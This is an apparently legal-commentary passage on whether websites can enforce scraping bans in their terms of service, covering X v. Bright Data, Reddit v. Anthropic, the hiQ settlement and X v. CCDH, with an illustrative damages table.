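In November 2024, Judge Alsup of the Northern District of California allowed X's contract claim over access to its servers but again rejected its claim over copying. X had rewritten its complaint to resolve the conflicts with copyright law that he had identified, but he thought the new version made some of them worse.

X now said that it claimed no exclusive copyright in its users' posts. Users could sell their posts to Bright Data, X argued, but Bright Data could not scrape them from X's platform without permission. This distinction has some merit, since a gallery can forbid visitors to photograph its paintings even if someone else owns the copyright in them. But the judge took X's disclaimer as a concession that the right to stop copying belonged to other people. He cited *Sybersound Records v. UAV* (2008), in which the Ninth Circuit had found state-law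 claims preempted even though the plaintiff, a maker of karaoke recordings, did not own the copyrights involved.

X argued that follower lists and similar data could not create any conflict, because they were not original enough for copyright. Judge Alsup replied that preemption can apply even to material that copyright does not protect.

X also claimed an interest in how it organised its data and in the insights people could draw from it. But it did not allege that Bright Data had copied that arrangement, and it admitted that scrapers or their clients had to discover any broader trends themselves.

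The judge compared X to a historian who collects quotations and facts in a manuscript, which a second historian then takes for another book. The first historian might reasonably feel cheated, but copyright law does not reward the labour of collecting. He could still have a claim if the second historian had gained access to the manuscript unlawfully, and the ruling left X in roughly the same position.

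X's remaining arguments were that Bright Data had weaker privacy policies, that X could not ensure the deletion of a user's data once someone had scraped it, and that Bright Data seemed willing to sell the data to anyone, including people who might use it for spam. Judge Alsup answered that these were reasons to bring claims about privacy or misuse, which X had not done. X was using its copying claims to stop unlicensed copying whether or not it harmed anyone's privacy.

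X also argued that the privacy violations were an unfair business practice under California law. The judge rejected this because a company suing a competitor on that basis must show a significant threat to competition, and he thought Bright Data's scraping might increase competition.

The privacy argument was unconvincing partly because X sold the same data itself. A platform that did not sell its users' posts would have a stronger claim, particularly if its terms targeted a specific harm, such as keeping copies of posts that users had deleted. Judge Alsup left room for such a claim but did not say what it would require.

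The ruling may also have left X a way to recover the money it mainly wanted. In its interference claim, X alleged that without Bright Data's tools, Bright Data's customers would have had to pay X for the data. Bright Data objected that X was seeking lost fees for scraping, which it could not prohibit. The judge let X pursue the fees because customers who could not enter the site could not have scraped it either, but he warned that the evidence might not support this theory. If it did, a platform could use an access claim to recover licensing fees it had failed to recover through a copying claim, so the distinction between the two claims would matter less than it seems to.

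### Objections to the ruling

The blog Property, intangible (2024) says Judge Alsup went much further than the Second Circuit had in *ML Genius*. His ruling does not bind other judges, even in his own district, and the Supreme Court precedent he relied on gives mixed support. *Goldstein v. California*, which he described as the Court's latest decision on conflict preemption by the Copyright Act, upheld a California law against pirating sound recordings. But the Court decided it in 1973, three years before Congress passed the current Copyright Act.

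Judge Alsup noted that *ProCD* had left room for copyright law to preempt some contracts. But he and Judge Easterbrook took very different views of a company that charges for data it does not own. ProCD wanted businesses to pay more than the public did, and Judge Easterbrook thought this could benefit everyone. X let people read posts for free but charged for bulk access, and Judge Alsup treated its wish for payment as evidence that its claim was really a copyright claim.

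The better way to reconcile the cases is to ask whether people could get the material elsewhere. Zeidenberg could have copied the numbers from telephone books, but a company that wants millions of posts from X has no comparable source, because asking each user would be impractical. Enforcing X's terms would therefore restrict public access to the facts in those posts much more than ProCD's licence restricted access to telephone numbers.

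Judge Alsup's treatment of fair use is more vulnerable. Rub expects critics to say that the judge came close to treating fair use as a right instead of a defence. People often agree not to do things that the law allows. An employee who signs a confidentiality agreement, for example, may promise not to publish extracts even if publishing them would be fair use. Judge Alsup could answer that such an agreement protects confidences and binds only one employee, but a court that sees fair use purely as a defence would find that a contract restricting it does not conflict with copyright law.

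The Ninth Circuit's decision in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* also supports the ruling less than Judge Alsup suggested. He quoted its warning about "information monopolies", but the court was considering whether a preliminary injunction would serve the public interest. It was not deciding whether copyright law preempted LinkedIn's terms. Rub also reports Kieran McCarthy's point that LinkedIn eventually won by enforcing its User Agreement.

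Even Rub, who strongly supports the ruling, doubted that it would settle the question. He likes conflict preemption because it is flexible. A judge can treat a charity differently from a data broker, or a clause that protects privacy differently from one that protects revenue. But this flexibility also makes it hard for a website's lawyers to predict whether their terms are enforceable.

If federal law preempts a ban on copying, a platform cannot revive the ban by rewording its terms, and Rub notes that choosing another state's law or courts will not help either. By contrast, a platform could avoid a loss like Meta's against Bright Data by writing terms that cover visitors without accounts.

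The ruling matters less for websites that own what they publish. Meeker, in *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues*, suggests that the reasoning might not hold where users did not write most of the content. When a newspaper forbids the copying of its own articles, it isn't taking a decision away from any other copyright owner. But the conflicts over fair use and unprotected facts would remain, and a judge would have to decide whether they were enough on their own to override the contract claim.

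### Open-source licences

Meeker, a technology licensing lawyer, raises a less obvious problem involving open-source software. Programmers release this software under standard licences that let anyone use and change it on certain conditions. The General Public License (GPL), for example, requires a company that distributes covered software to make the source code available. Copyright owners have usually enforced these licences by suing for infringement.

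The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, sued the television maker Vizio for breach of contract. It asked the court to order Vizio to release source code and did not seek damages or any copyright remedy. Vizio moved the case to federal court, but the judge there sent it back to state court, where it was awaiting trial when Meeker wrote in May 2024.

Meeker sees a resemblance between the Conservancy's case and X's. The GPL is a standard document that one side offers to everyone, and the Conservancy was enforcing it over code that other people had written. Judge Alsup's reasoning about owners' choices is the most worrying for the Conservancy, because a programmer may prefer to overlook a company's breach of the GPL, and a contract suit by someone else would override that choice.

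The other parts of his reasoning apply much less well to the GPL. The programmers chose the GPL because they wanted recipients of the software to have the source code, so a suit to obtain it usually carries out their wishes. X's users had not made a similar choice about scraping. The GPL also does not forbid fair use, and the Conservancy wanted to make code more widely available, whereas X wanted to charge for access to posts. A judge could follow the X ruling and still enforce the GPL, although Vizio or another defendant would have a new argument.

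### Later rulings

Skadden predicted that more companies accused of scraping would argue conflict preemption, and Rub noted that defendants had already raised it in a few other pending cases. X and Bright Data settled in principle before there was a final judgment for X to appeal, so the Ninth Circuit did not review Judge Alsup's reasoning in that case.

The New York rulings in the Ziff Davis and SerpApi cases do not test it either, because Judges Stein and Engelmayer dismissed the state-law claims under section 301.

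In March 2026, Judge Thompson, who sits in the same district as Judge Alsup, found that Reddit's claims against Anthropic, including breach of contract, were not preempted and sent them back to state court, as Crowell & Moring report. Her order is more favourable to a platform's contract claim than the X ruling, but does not directly reject that ruling. She was deciding whether the case belonged in federal court, which depended on whether the Copyright Act had completely displaced Reddit's claims. Conflict preemption is normally a defence, which a company can raise in state court but cannot use to move a case to federal court.

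## Reddit's contract claim against Anthropic

Reddit's suit against Anthropic is the leading test of whether a website can enforce its terms of service against an AI developer. Reddit makes five claims, the first for breach of contract and none for copyright infringement. The companies have argued mostly about preemption, first in federal court and then in state court. More than a year after Reddit sued, no judge had weighed any evidence about whether Anthropic broke the contract.

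### What Reddit alleges

Reddit filed a 28-page complaint in San Francisco on June 4, 2025, asking for damages and an injunction, according to PPC Land. Reddit repeated the main allegations in its motion to remand.

The earliest allegations concern training. In December 2021, Anthropic researchers published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper about teaching models which of two texts people prefer. To get examples from Reddit, the researchers paired comment sequences and labelled as better the one whose last comment had more upvotes. They prepared about 1.1 million pairs this way and picked out more than fifty of Reddit's forums for the quality of their data.

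The passages Reddit quotes from the paper show that Anthropic used the comments, but not who collected them. If Anthropic got them from a dataset someone else compiled, it could argue that it never visited Reddit and so never accepted its terms. Reddit also cites Claude's answers about having been trained on Reddit data. These answers are weak evidence, because a chatbot can give a plausible account of its training without having any record of it.

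Reddit's evidence about later crawling is more specific. In July 2024, after Reddit's chief executive accused Anthropic of exploiting its content, an Anthropic spokesperson said that Reddit had "been on our block list for web crawling since mid-May". Reddit says its audit logs show that Anthropic's bots visited the site more than 100,000 times in the months that followed.

Reddit's User Agreement applies to all visitors, human or automated. It forbids them to scrape the site without Reddit's written consent, to exploit its services or content commercially without an agreement, or to crawl it in ways that its robots.txt file does not allow. Judge Stein held in the Ziff Davis case that a robots.txt file is not a technical barrier. But a contract claim requires only a broken promise, so a crawler that ignores the file may breach Reddit's terms without circumventing a barrier.

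According to the complaint, Anthropic accepted these terms each time it or its bots accessed the site. Access alone would rarely bind a casual visitor, but Reddit also alleges that Anthropic kept scraping after Reddit told it that scraping violated the agreement. Under Judge Alsup's reasoning in the X case, scraping with that knowledge could form a contract. The argument is stronger for the 2024 visits than for anything Anthropic collected in 2021, unless Reddit can prove that Anthropic already knew the terms then.

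### Deleted posts and the other claims

Reddit's Privacy Policy is part of its User Agreement, and Reddit says that it owes users meaningful control over what they post. It therefore requires companies that license its data to remove posts that users delete, and to connect to a Compliance API that automatically notifies them when someone deletes a post or comment. Google and OpenAI have licences with such protections. Anthropic has no licence, so Reddit argues that a post someone wrote "during a moment of vulnerability" and later deleted may remain on Anthropic's servers and in its models.

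In its tortious interference claim, Reddit accuses Anthropic of making it harder for Reddit to keep its promises to users, by training on their posts with no way to honour deletions. X, by contrast, had accused Bright Data of helping X's customers break their promises to X.

Reddit may struggle to identify a promise to its users that Anthropic disrupted. When a user deletes a post, Reddit can still remove it from its site and notify its licensees, whatever Anthropic does. If Reddit promised only to impose conditions on companies that license its data, Anthropic, which has no licence, has not stopped it from doing so. Reddit has a better argument if it promised users more general control over their posts. Reddit also lists Anthropic's refusal to buy a licence as interference, but this argument is weak because companies are normally free to turn down a contract.

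The small number of alleged visits weakens Reddit's trespass claim. Reddit has more than 100 million users a day, so even if each loaded only one page, 100,000 visits over several months would equal about a thousandth of one day's traffic. X's trespass claim survived on allegations of a far heavier load. Reddit says that large-scale scraping can degrade its service, and that Anthropic's conduct would do more damage if it continued or others copied it. The second argument resembles the one that helped eBay against Bidder's Edge.

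Reddit's one concrete cost is what it pays content delivery networks, which serve its pages to users around the world. They charge by the amount of content they deliver, so every bot visit adds to the bill. This added expense is a plausible loss from a breach of contract, though probably a small one for this number of visits. It supports a trespass claim less well, because a larger bill does not mean that Reddit's own servers worked any worse.

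The remaining two claims depend heavily on the others. Reddit brought unjust enrichment as an alternative in case it cannot prove a contract. It based the unfair competition claim on the alleged trespass and interference, and on Anthropic's allegedly false statement that it had stopped scraping.

### Anthropic's argument that this is a copyright case

Anthropic says the suit is about copying. In its September 2025 filing, it described the essence of the complaint as an allegation that it copied users' posts "without paying licensing fees to Reddit", as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic argues for keeping Reddit data scraping lawsuit in federal court* (2025). According to Bloomberg Government, Anthropic argued that Reddit "artfully" presented a copyright claim as contract and tort because Reddit does not own the copyright in those posts.

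Reddit's account of its losses gives this argument some support. Reddit lists lost licensing revenue first among the damage from the breach, ahead of server costs, and says that Anthropic gained billions of dollars by free-riding. The server costs of 100,000 visits could not explain billions of dollars. The value came from the text, and a copyright owner would also ask for payment for copying text.

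Reddit answers by analogy that whether Anthropic may steal books from a bookshop is a different question from whether it may train models on books it acquired lawfully. The distinction is sound, but the analogy assumes that Anthropic took the posts unlawfully, which is what the companies disagree about. Also, unlike a bookshop that loses a stolen book, Reddit still has its posts, and it lets the public read them for free.

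At a hearing before Judge Trina Thompson on March 24, 2026, Anthropic's lawyer, Ragesh Tangri, argued that scraping data amounts to copying it, and the judge pressed him on the point, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Primed to Remand Reddit’s Anthropic AI Scraping Suit* (2026). Rijo reports from the transcript that Anthropic's counsel agreed with the judge that Reddit's terms allow bots onto the site but prohibit scraping.

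Both sides can use that concession. It helps Reddit by suggesting that visitors may enter only on certain conditions, one of which Anthropic ignored. But it also helps Anthropic, because if a bot may load a page, the breach begins only when it extracts the text, and it is then hard to identify anything the bot did wrong except copy. Reddit's best reply is that the User Agreement restricts the method and purpose of a visit as well as the copying. A person who copied the same post by hand would not have broken the rule against automated collection.

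### The move to federal court

Anthropic moved the case to federal court on July 3, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit’s AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025) reports that Anthropic argued copyright law preempted the contract, unjust enrichment and interference claims and parts of the unfair competition claim. Anthropic accepted that copyright law did not preempt the trespass claim. On August 1, the companies paused the case to try mediation. They did not reach a settlement, and Reddit then asked the judge to send the case back to state court.

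A defendant normally can't move a state-law case to federal court just because it has a defence under federal law, even if both sides agree that the defence is the only real issue. Federal courts can also hear state-law disputes between citizens of different states, but Reddit and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco.

Anthropic therefore had to rely on complete preemption. Under this doctrine, a federal statute replaces a type of state-law claim so thoroughly that courts treat the claim as federal from the start. Reddit pointed out that the Supreme Court had identified only three statutes with this effect, which deal with labour relations, employee benefits and national bank interest rates. The Ninth Circuit had not decided whether the Copyright Act also has it. Anthropic replied that several courts, including the Northern District of California, had treated claims like Reddit's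 as completely preempted.

Anthropic also cited Judge Alsup's ruling against X. Reddit answered that the ruling concerned conflict preemption, an ordinary defence that cannot justify moving a case to federal court. Reddit therefore did not have to argue about whether Judge Alsup was right.

Reddit had helpful precedents for its contract claim. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit considered a video game company's terms against automated play and said that the Copyright Act's preemption clause "usually does not affect private contracts". In *Craigslist v. 3Taps* (2013), the Northern District of California let Craigslist enforce its terms on access to and use of its site. Reddit also had a lighter burden than Anthropic before Judge Thompson, because a federal judge must send a case back to state court if there is any doubt about whether it belongs in federal court.

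### The remand order

Judge Thompson signed the remand order on March 28, 2026, and the court entered it on March 30. She used the two steps of section 301 to decide whether copyright law had completely preempted Reddit's claims. Anthropic won the first step because she thought Reddit's collection of discussions was the kind of material that copyright covers, but she found an extra element in all five claims, which decided the second step in Reddit's favor.

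According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, the extra element in the breach of contract claim consisted of the User Agreement's limits on how visitors may access the site and its ban on conduct that impairs Reddit's systems. Crowell & Moring report that the judge also relied on the restriction on scraping for commercial use. That restriction is closer to copyright than the other two because it depends partly on what a company does with the posts after it has them, and a copyright owner can also charge for commercial copying.

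She found that the unjust enrichment claim involved more than profiting from content without paying for it, because Reddit alleged that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards, broken access restrictions and misrepresented its compliance. This is one of the more doubtful parts of the order. Anthropic would have gained the same benefit from the posts without bypassing any safeguards, so the bypassing is more relevant to how it got the text than to why it should pay for it. Judge Stein had dismissed Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim three months earlier, and in July 2026 Judge Engelmayer dismissed Reddit's in its SerpApi case, as Loeb & Loeb report.

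Judge Thompson gave the same reasons for the trespass claim, which Anthropic had not said was preempted.

In the interference claim, the extra element was users' privacy. The judge recognised that copyright law preempts such a claim when the plaintiff is really trying to recover for infringement, Crowell & Moring report. But she thought Reddit was trying to enforce its users' contractual privacy rights, and that these were unrelated to the rights to reproduce and distribute a work. This is probably the strongest part of her reasoning on preemption, because a person who deletes an embarrassing post usually wants people to stop seeing it, even if nobody could own the words.

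The unfair competition claim had three branches, and she found something extra in each. The trespass and interference claims supported the "unlawful" branch. For the "fraudulent" branch, Reddit alleged that Anthropic publicly claimed to honour robots.txt files but ignored Reddit's. For the "unfair" branch, she relied on the allegation that Anthropic had misappropriated Reddit's content, which is hard to distinguish from an allegation of copying.

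She summed up the claims as arising from breaches of "contractual restrictions on the method and purpose of access", along with trespass, interference with privacy promises and misrepresentation, in a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026). If a judge split Reddit's contract claim as Judge Alsup split X's, a restriction on the purpose of access could count as a rule about access or a rule about copying, because a ban on entering the site to collect training data restricts both.

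### What the order leaves open

Judge Thompson found that the User Agreement bound Anthropic and that Anthropic intentionally disrupted Reddit's contracts with users. Both findings rest only on the complaint, although she wrote that Reddit "has met its burden of proof by demonstrating" the disruption, which reads like a verdict. At the hearing, Anthropic's counsel had called Reddit's contract theory "an allegation of a bargain", and Reddit still has to prove that the bargain existed.

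The order does not settle preemption either. Because courts remand doubtful cases, Reddit could win a remand on a close preemption question and might still lose on that question later, when Anthropic raised preemption as a defence.

Loeb & Loeb and Crowell & Moring both describe Judge Thompson's analysis under section 301, and neither mentions conflict preemption. The judge did not need to discuss it, because a conflict with the Copyright Act could not have kept the case in federal court. Anthropic could therefore still raise conflict preemption, the argument that defeated X's copying claims, when the case returned to state court in San Francisco.

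### The demurrer

In a demurrer filed in June 2026, Anthropic argued that the rights Reddit asserted were "equivalent to, but in conflict with" those copyright law gives, as quoted in MLex's *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues* (2026). Section 301 uses the word "equivalent", and "in conflict" suggests Judge Alsup's approach, so Anthropic appears to be relying on both.

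Anthropic also argued that Reddit had not alleged enough facts to support a claim. This argument could matter most for trespass, which copyright law does not preempt. Reddit's description of the harm to its servers is closer to the one in X's first complaint, which failed, than to the one in X's second.

Reddit opposed the demurrer, and Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court heard nearly two hours of argument on August 12, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Anthropic said that the claims ultimately rest on copying publicly available content. Reddit replied that Anthropic had also violated its privacy policies and other obligations about the use of people's data. Miller (2026) reports in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* that the judge questioned Anthropic's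 position intensively and seemed receptive to the privacy argument, but gave no sign of how he would rule.

No ruling on the demurrer was known as of September 26, 2026, the date of Rijo's article, the most recent account of the case.

A ruling for Reddit on the demurrer would not necessarily mean that all of its contract theory is sound, because a demurrer generally has to defeat a claim in full. The contract claim could go forward even if only the part about access is valid. Judge Kahn might then postpone deciding whether Reddit can recover licensing fees.

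### How Reddit's case differs from X's

Most of Judge Alsup's objections to X's terms also apply to Reddit's. Reddit displays posts that belong to its users, offers everyone the same standard terms and sells licences to the data. Its terms also require permission for scraping even if the copying would be fair use.

Reddit tried to answer the objection that such terms work like a copyright. It said it was enforcing a contract only against Anthropic and claimed no "right against the world", and that its users remained free to assert their own copyrights. But in the same motion it said that everyone who wants to access and use its content must accept the User Agreement. If that is true, few people outside the contract can copy the posts freely. Users' freedom to assert their copyrights also doesn't resolve Judge Alsup's concern about users who are happy for others to copy their posts. Reddit's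 terms override that choice as much as X's did.

Privacy is a more promising way to distinguish Reddit's case from X's. Judge Alsup discounted X's privacy concerns because X had brought no claim based on them, whereas Reddit included its duties to users in its interference claim from the start. Reddit also sells data, but it says that its licensees must honour deletions and that it has built a system to notify them when posts are deleted. A judge could therefore accept that Reddit's interest in controlling the posts goes beyond licence fees.

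That interest does not justify Reddit's entire ban. Many of the posts that Anthropic allegedly scraped are presumably still on the site, and their authors may never want to delete them. The ban covers those posts too, and it would apply even to a scraper that promised to remove every post a user deleted. A term requiring anyone who collects posts to honour deletions would protect users more directly and interfere less with copying that copyright law allows. Reddit can reply that it could not enforce such a term against an unknown scraper, and that requiring consent in advance is the only practical way to make companies agree to honour deletions.

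The precedents that carry the most weight in Reddit's case also differ from those in X's. Neither Judge Alsup's ruling nor Judge Thompson's binds a California state judge. Judge Kahn has more reason to look at *Kabehie v. Zoland* (2002), a California appellate decision on when copyright law preempts a contract claim. In *Craigslist v. 3Taps*, the federal judge distinguished *Kabehie* as a case about a "bare substitute for copyright protection", whereas Craigslist's terms governed access to its website and permissible uses of it. Reddit says its terms are like Craigslist's. Anthropic's case is stronger if Judge Kahn thinks Reddit's rules about bots and access exist mainly to stop unlicensed copying.

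## Damages, injunctions and defences to enforcement

A platform that proves a scraper broke its terms may still recover very little money, because contract damages compensate for loss and scraping copies data without removing it. The platform's largest claims, such as those for unpaid licence fees or lost advertising, are often the hardest to prove. An injunction against further scraping can be more valuable to the platform than damages, although the scraper may have a defence even if the platform proves a breach.

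### Measuring the loss

A court awarding contract damages tries to put the plaintiff where it would have been if both sides had kept their promises. The plaintiff cannot recover more than that, as Judge Charles Breyer explained in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (2024), a case about a nonprofit that scraped X. The scraper's profits are therefore not the usual measure of damages. Even if Anthropic gained billions of dollars from Reddit's posts, as Reddit alleges, Reddit would normally have to prove its own losses.

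The cost of handling a scraper's requests is the easiest loss to connect to a ban on automated access. In May 2024, the Northern District of California dismissed X's access-based contract claim against Bright Data because the only damage X had described came from the copying and sale of data. The court let the claim proceed in November, once X alleged that scrapers had forced it to buy extra servers.

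Few websites could claim server costs close to those X alleged, and many platforms would rather claim the fee the scraper avoided. X, for example, sells data through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another.

A platform claiming this fee has to show what the scraper would have done if it had obeyed the terms. The scraper might have bought a licence or managed without the data, in which case the platform lost no sale. Evidence that the scraper had asked for a quote or bought similar data elsewhere would help the platform. The platform would also have to subtract from the fee what it would have spent on supplying the data.

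### Why a lost fee raises preemption again

A licence fee is usually a payment for permission to copy. If a court awards that fee as damages, the platform gets much the same remedy as a copyright owner gets from an infringer who should have bought a licence, even if the platform's ban on copying is preempted.

In November 2024, Judge Alsup of the Northern District of California let X seek lost API fees in its interference claim, on the theory that customers would have had to pay for the data if they had been kept off the site. At that stage, X only had to explain plausibly how the wrongful access caused the loss. Judge Alsup did not separately address whether lost fees would also count in the access-based contract claim.

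X's theory is weakest for data that a customer could have collected without breaking the access rules. In the same order, Judge Alsup quoted a 2003 ruling in *Ticketmaster v. Tickets.com*, in which Judge Harry Hupp said nobody could have complained if a secretary had copied facts from Ticketmaster's pages by hand. A customer who wanted a few hundred public posts from X could have copied them by hand for free. X would have a better argument about a customer who wanted millions of posts, which would be impractical to copy by hand, or posts behind a login, which would require an account.

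### Nominal and liquidated damages

Nominal damages are a token sum for a breach that caused no provable loss. In the May ruling, the Northern District of California quoted one decision that a breach without damage "is not actionable" under California law, but added that nominal damages may be available without actual damages. Those statements are hard to reconcile. Judge Alsup did not have to choose between them, but he dismissed the access claim because X had not connected any damage to the access, so a platform would be unwise to rely on nominal damages to avoid dismissal.

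A platform can try to avoid this problem with liquidated damages, a sum the contract fixes in advance as payment for a breach. X's terms contain such a clause. According to MLex's *X Corp. must face US antitrust claims in data-scraping case, judge rules* (2025), Judge Alsup thought the clause could deter businesses from buying scraped data.

California courts generally enforce a liquidated damages clause between businesses unless it was unreasonable when the parties made the contract. In a consumer contract, the clause is valid only if the actual loss would be impracticable or extremely difficult to work out. In either case, the sum should estimate the loss, and a court may refuse to enforce a penalty meant to frighten people into compliance.

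Platforms can argue that harm from scraping is hard to measure, which is true of server load and user privacy but less true of lost sales if the platform publishes a price list. If the drafter sets a charge far above the API price, it may look like a penalty. A charge close to the API price looks like a licence fee for copying, which exposes it to the preemption argument. A charge based on server costs would be easier to defend but would usually bring in much less.

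### The same scrape under each measure

Suppose a company bound by a restaurant-review site's terms scrapes 20 million reviews in a month. The terms forbid automated access and copying, and the site sells the reviews through an API. The figures below are invented.

| Measure | Calculation | Amount | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added server cost | Extra capacity bought because of this scraper | $40,000 | Separating its traffic from everyone else's |
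| Avoided API fee | 20 million reviews at $50 per thousand | $1,000,000 | Proving a lost sale and avoiding preemption |
| Nominal damages | A token sum | $1 | A court may require actual damage |
| Liquidated damages | 20 million reviews at $200 per thousand | $4,000,000 | Showing that the charge is not a penalty |

The fee could shrink once the parties exchange evidence. If the company's budget shows that it would have bought only 5 million reviews, the lost sale falls to $250,000, less the cost of supplying them. The site also could not simply add the full fee to the server cost. If the company had bought the reviews, the site would have spent something on delivering them through the API, so adding both amounts could leave the site better off than if the company had kept its promise.

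If the site can prove only the $40,000, its legal fees could easily exceed its damages, but it might still sue to stop further scraping.

### When courts order a scraper to stop

Before granting an injunction for a breach, a federal court generally asks whether the plaintiff faces an injury that money cannot adequately repair, whether the hardship to each side favours an order, and whether the order would harm the public interest. A plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must also show a good enough chance of winning.

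Continued scraping is a reasonable basis for an injunction, because the platform would otherwise have to sue again after every breach. But a platform that sells the same data at a listed price will find it harder to argue that money cannot compensate it. Reddit has a stronger argument about deleted posts, because a licence fee paid to Reddit does not give users back control over what they deleted.

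eBay obtained a preliminary injunction against Bidder's Edge in 2000, but that same year Judge Hupp refused one to Ticketmaster. He thought Ticketmaster was trying to protect "its expensively developed basic information" from a competitor and had no legal way to do so. The Northern District of California later quoted that passage against X.

Preemption also limits what an injunction can forbid. If a platform has a valid claim only over access, a court can order the scraper to stop creating fake accounts or evading limits on traffic. An order against selling public posts the scraper already has would be harder to justify, because it would enforce the ban on copying.

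### The hiQ settlement and trained models

LinkedIn got much broader relief from hiQ through a settlement in December 2022, a month after Judge Chen found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's User Agreement. The law firm Orrick (2022) reports that hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and LinkedIn gave up all other monetary relief. hiQ also accepted a permanent ban on scraping or accessing LinkedIn without written permission, directly or through others, logged in or not. It could no longer develop, use or sell software for collecting data from the site.

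The $500,000 covered breach of contract, claims under federal and state computer-access laws, trespass to chattels, misappropriation, and a sanction for hiQ's destruction of evidence, according to National Law Review's *LinkedIn’s Data Scraping Battle with hiQ Labs Ends with Proposed Judgment*. It therefore does not show how much the breach of contract alone was worth. hiQ was already defunct, as Neuburger notes in *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022), so it had little business left to protect.

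hiQ also had to destroy the source code, data and algorithms it had created from scraped profiles. That comes close to an order to destroy a trained model, but a defendant can agree to more than a court would have imposed. ZwillGen's *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (2022) points out that hiQ's concessions about its liability under the computer-access laws set no precedent, because they were part of an agreement. The companies also gave up any further appeal in the *Stip. & Prop. Consent Judgment & Permanent Injunction* (2022), so the Ninth Circuit did not review Judge Chen's contract ruling.

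A platform would have more trouble getting a court to order an unwilling AI developer to destroy a model. Its best starting point would be an express clause in its terms requiring the developer to delete scraped data and anything built from it. Without one, the platform would have to persuade a judge that damages and an order against future scraping were not enough. The developer could answer that the platform's pages were a tiny part of the training data and that destroying the model would also destroy the value of everything else that went into it.

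The platform would also face preemption again, because it objects that the developer copied text to make the model, and the Copyright Act already lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies for the benefit of copyright owners. A narrower order would be easier to defend. For example, a court might require a developer to remove from its stored datasets any posts that users have since deleted, because that would protect the users' privacy without changing the finished model.

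### Losses the scraper could not foresee

A platform may be unable to recover even a large loss, because contract damages normally cover only losses that the parties had in mind, or could reasonably have foreseen, when they made the contract. This rule was an obstacle for X when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that reports on harmful content on social media.

In February 2023 CCDH published a report about accounts that Twitter had banned and Elon Musk had reinstated. CCDH estimated that ten of them would bring Twitter up to $19 million a year in advertising revenue, and said that its researchers had collected the accounts' tweets with a scraping tool. X sued for breach of contract, among other claims. It alleged that at least eight companies paused their advertising after seeing CCDH's publications, and that it lost at least tens of millions of dollars.

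CCDH disputed that it had broken X's terms, but in March 2024 Judge Breyer dismissed the contract claim on damages grounds alone. He distinguished general damages, which follow directly and necessarily from a breach, from special damages, which arise from the parties' particular circumstances. A plaintiff can recover special damages only if the other side knew or should have known of those circumstances when it made the contract. The classic case is *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), in which an English mill owner could not recover lost profits from a carrier who delivered a broken crankshaft late, because he had not told the carrier that the mill could not run without it.

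CCDH accepted Twitter's terms in 2019, before Musk owned the company and when its moderation policies were meant to limit harmful and misleading posts. Judge Breyer thought CCDH could not have foreseen that a new owner would bring back tens of thousands of banned accounts, that CCDH would report on them, and that advertisers would leave as a result.

X replied that its terms had warned users that its policies might change. The judge said this would make any policy change foreseeable and nearly eliminate the foreseeability requirement. X also suggested that CCDH had accepted newer terms by continuing to use the site, but the version in force when the report came out dated from June 2022, before Musk bought the company.

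This rule protects an ordinary commercial scraper less. A company that reads a ban on scraping next to an offer of paid API access can easily foresee that scraping may cost the platform a sale. Rub sees weaknesses in the foreseeability reasoning and thinks platforms can probably solve the problem, for example by stating in their terms that scraping could cost them advertising revenue.

### Contract claims over critical speech

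Better drafting would not fix X's other problem, that its losses came from what CCDH had said. At the hearing, X conceded that it would have suffered none of the damages it alleged if CCDH had scraped the tweets and then thrown them away.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it hard for a public figure to win damages over a publication. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court held that such a plaintiff must meet the requirements of a defamation claim even when suing for something else. The plaintiff must show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

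X relied on *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), in which newspapers had promised a source confidentiality and then printed his name, and he lost his job. The Supreme Court let his claim go ahead because the information was true, so he was not using the claim to avoid the rules of defamation, and because he sought compensation for his lost job and earnings, not for harm to his reputation. X said it had also lost money, but Judge Breyer thought it wanted damages for harm to its reputation without having to prove defamation. As Rub summarises the ruling, the judge treated the contract claim as a disguised defamation claim, which the First Amendment did not allow.

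The judge also applied California's anti-SLAPP statute, which lets defendants ask a court to strike weak claims that arise from speech on public issues. He treated CCDH's scraping as newsgathering, so the statute protected the collection of the data as well as the report. This did not excuse a breach, but X had to show at the start of the case that it had a probability of winning.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, says that it and the American Civil Liberties Union argued in support of CCDH that X's scraping ban, as applied to CCDH, should be void as contrary to the public interest. Judge Breyer did not decide that question. Voiding the ban would have protected researchers even from claims for server costs or an API fee, while his decision on damages leaves them open to such claims.

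The speech defence is therefore most useful to someone who publishes criticism based on scraped data. An AI developer that scrapes posts to train a commercial model would have trouble using it against a claim for a lost licence sale, because that loss does not depend on anything the developer said about the platform.

The Ninth Circuit had heard X's appeal by October 2026. The judges appeared sceptical, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned the contract damages, and another doubted that X could hold the nonprofits liable for publishing true information.

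### Bright Data's antitrust counterclaims

In December 2024, three weeks after X won permission to file its new complaint, Bright Data filed antitrust counterclaims challenging X's terms (*Catching Up on the Heavyweight Scraping Battle Between X and Bright Data*, 2025). It objected to terms that barred X's users from scraping and from dealing with scrapers.

X's ban on facilitating breaches was central to this argument. According to MLex's summary of the April 2025 ruling, Judge Alsup found that the ban barred X's data customers, and any other X user, from ever buying from a business that scrapes X's public pages. Most companies that want data from X probably also have an account there. According to Calcalist, Bright Data argued that the terms therefore worked like exclusive contracts covering nearly the entire market. Buyers who broke the terms also risked liquidated damages.

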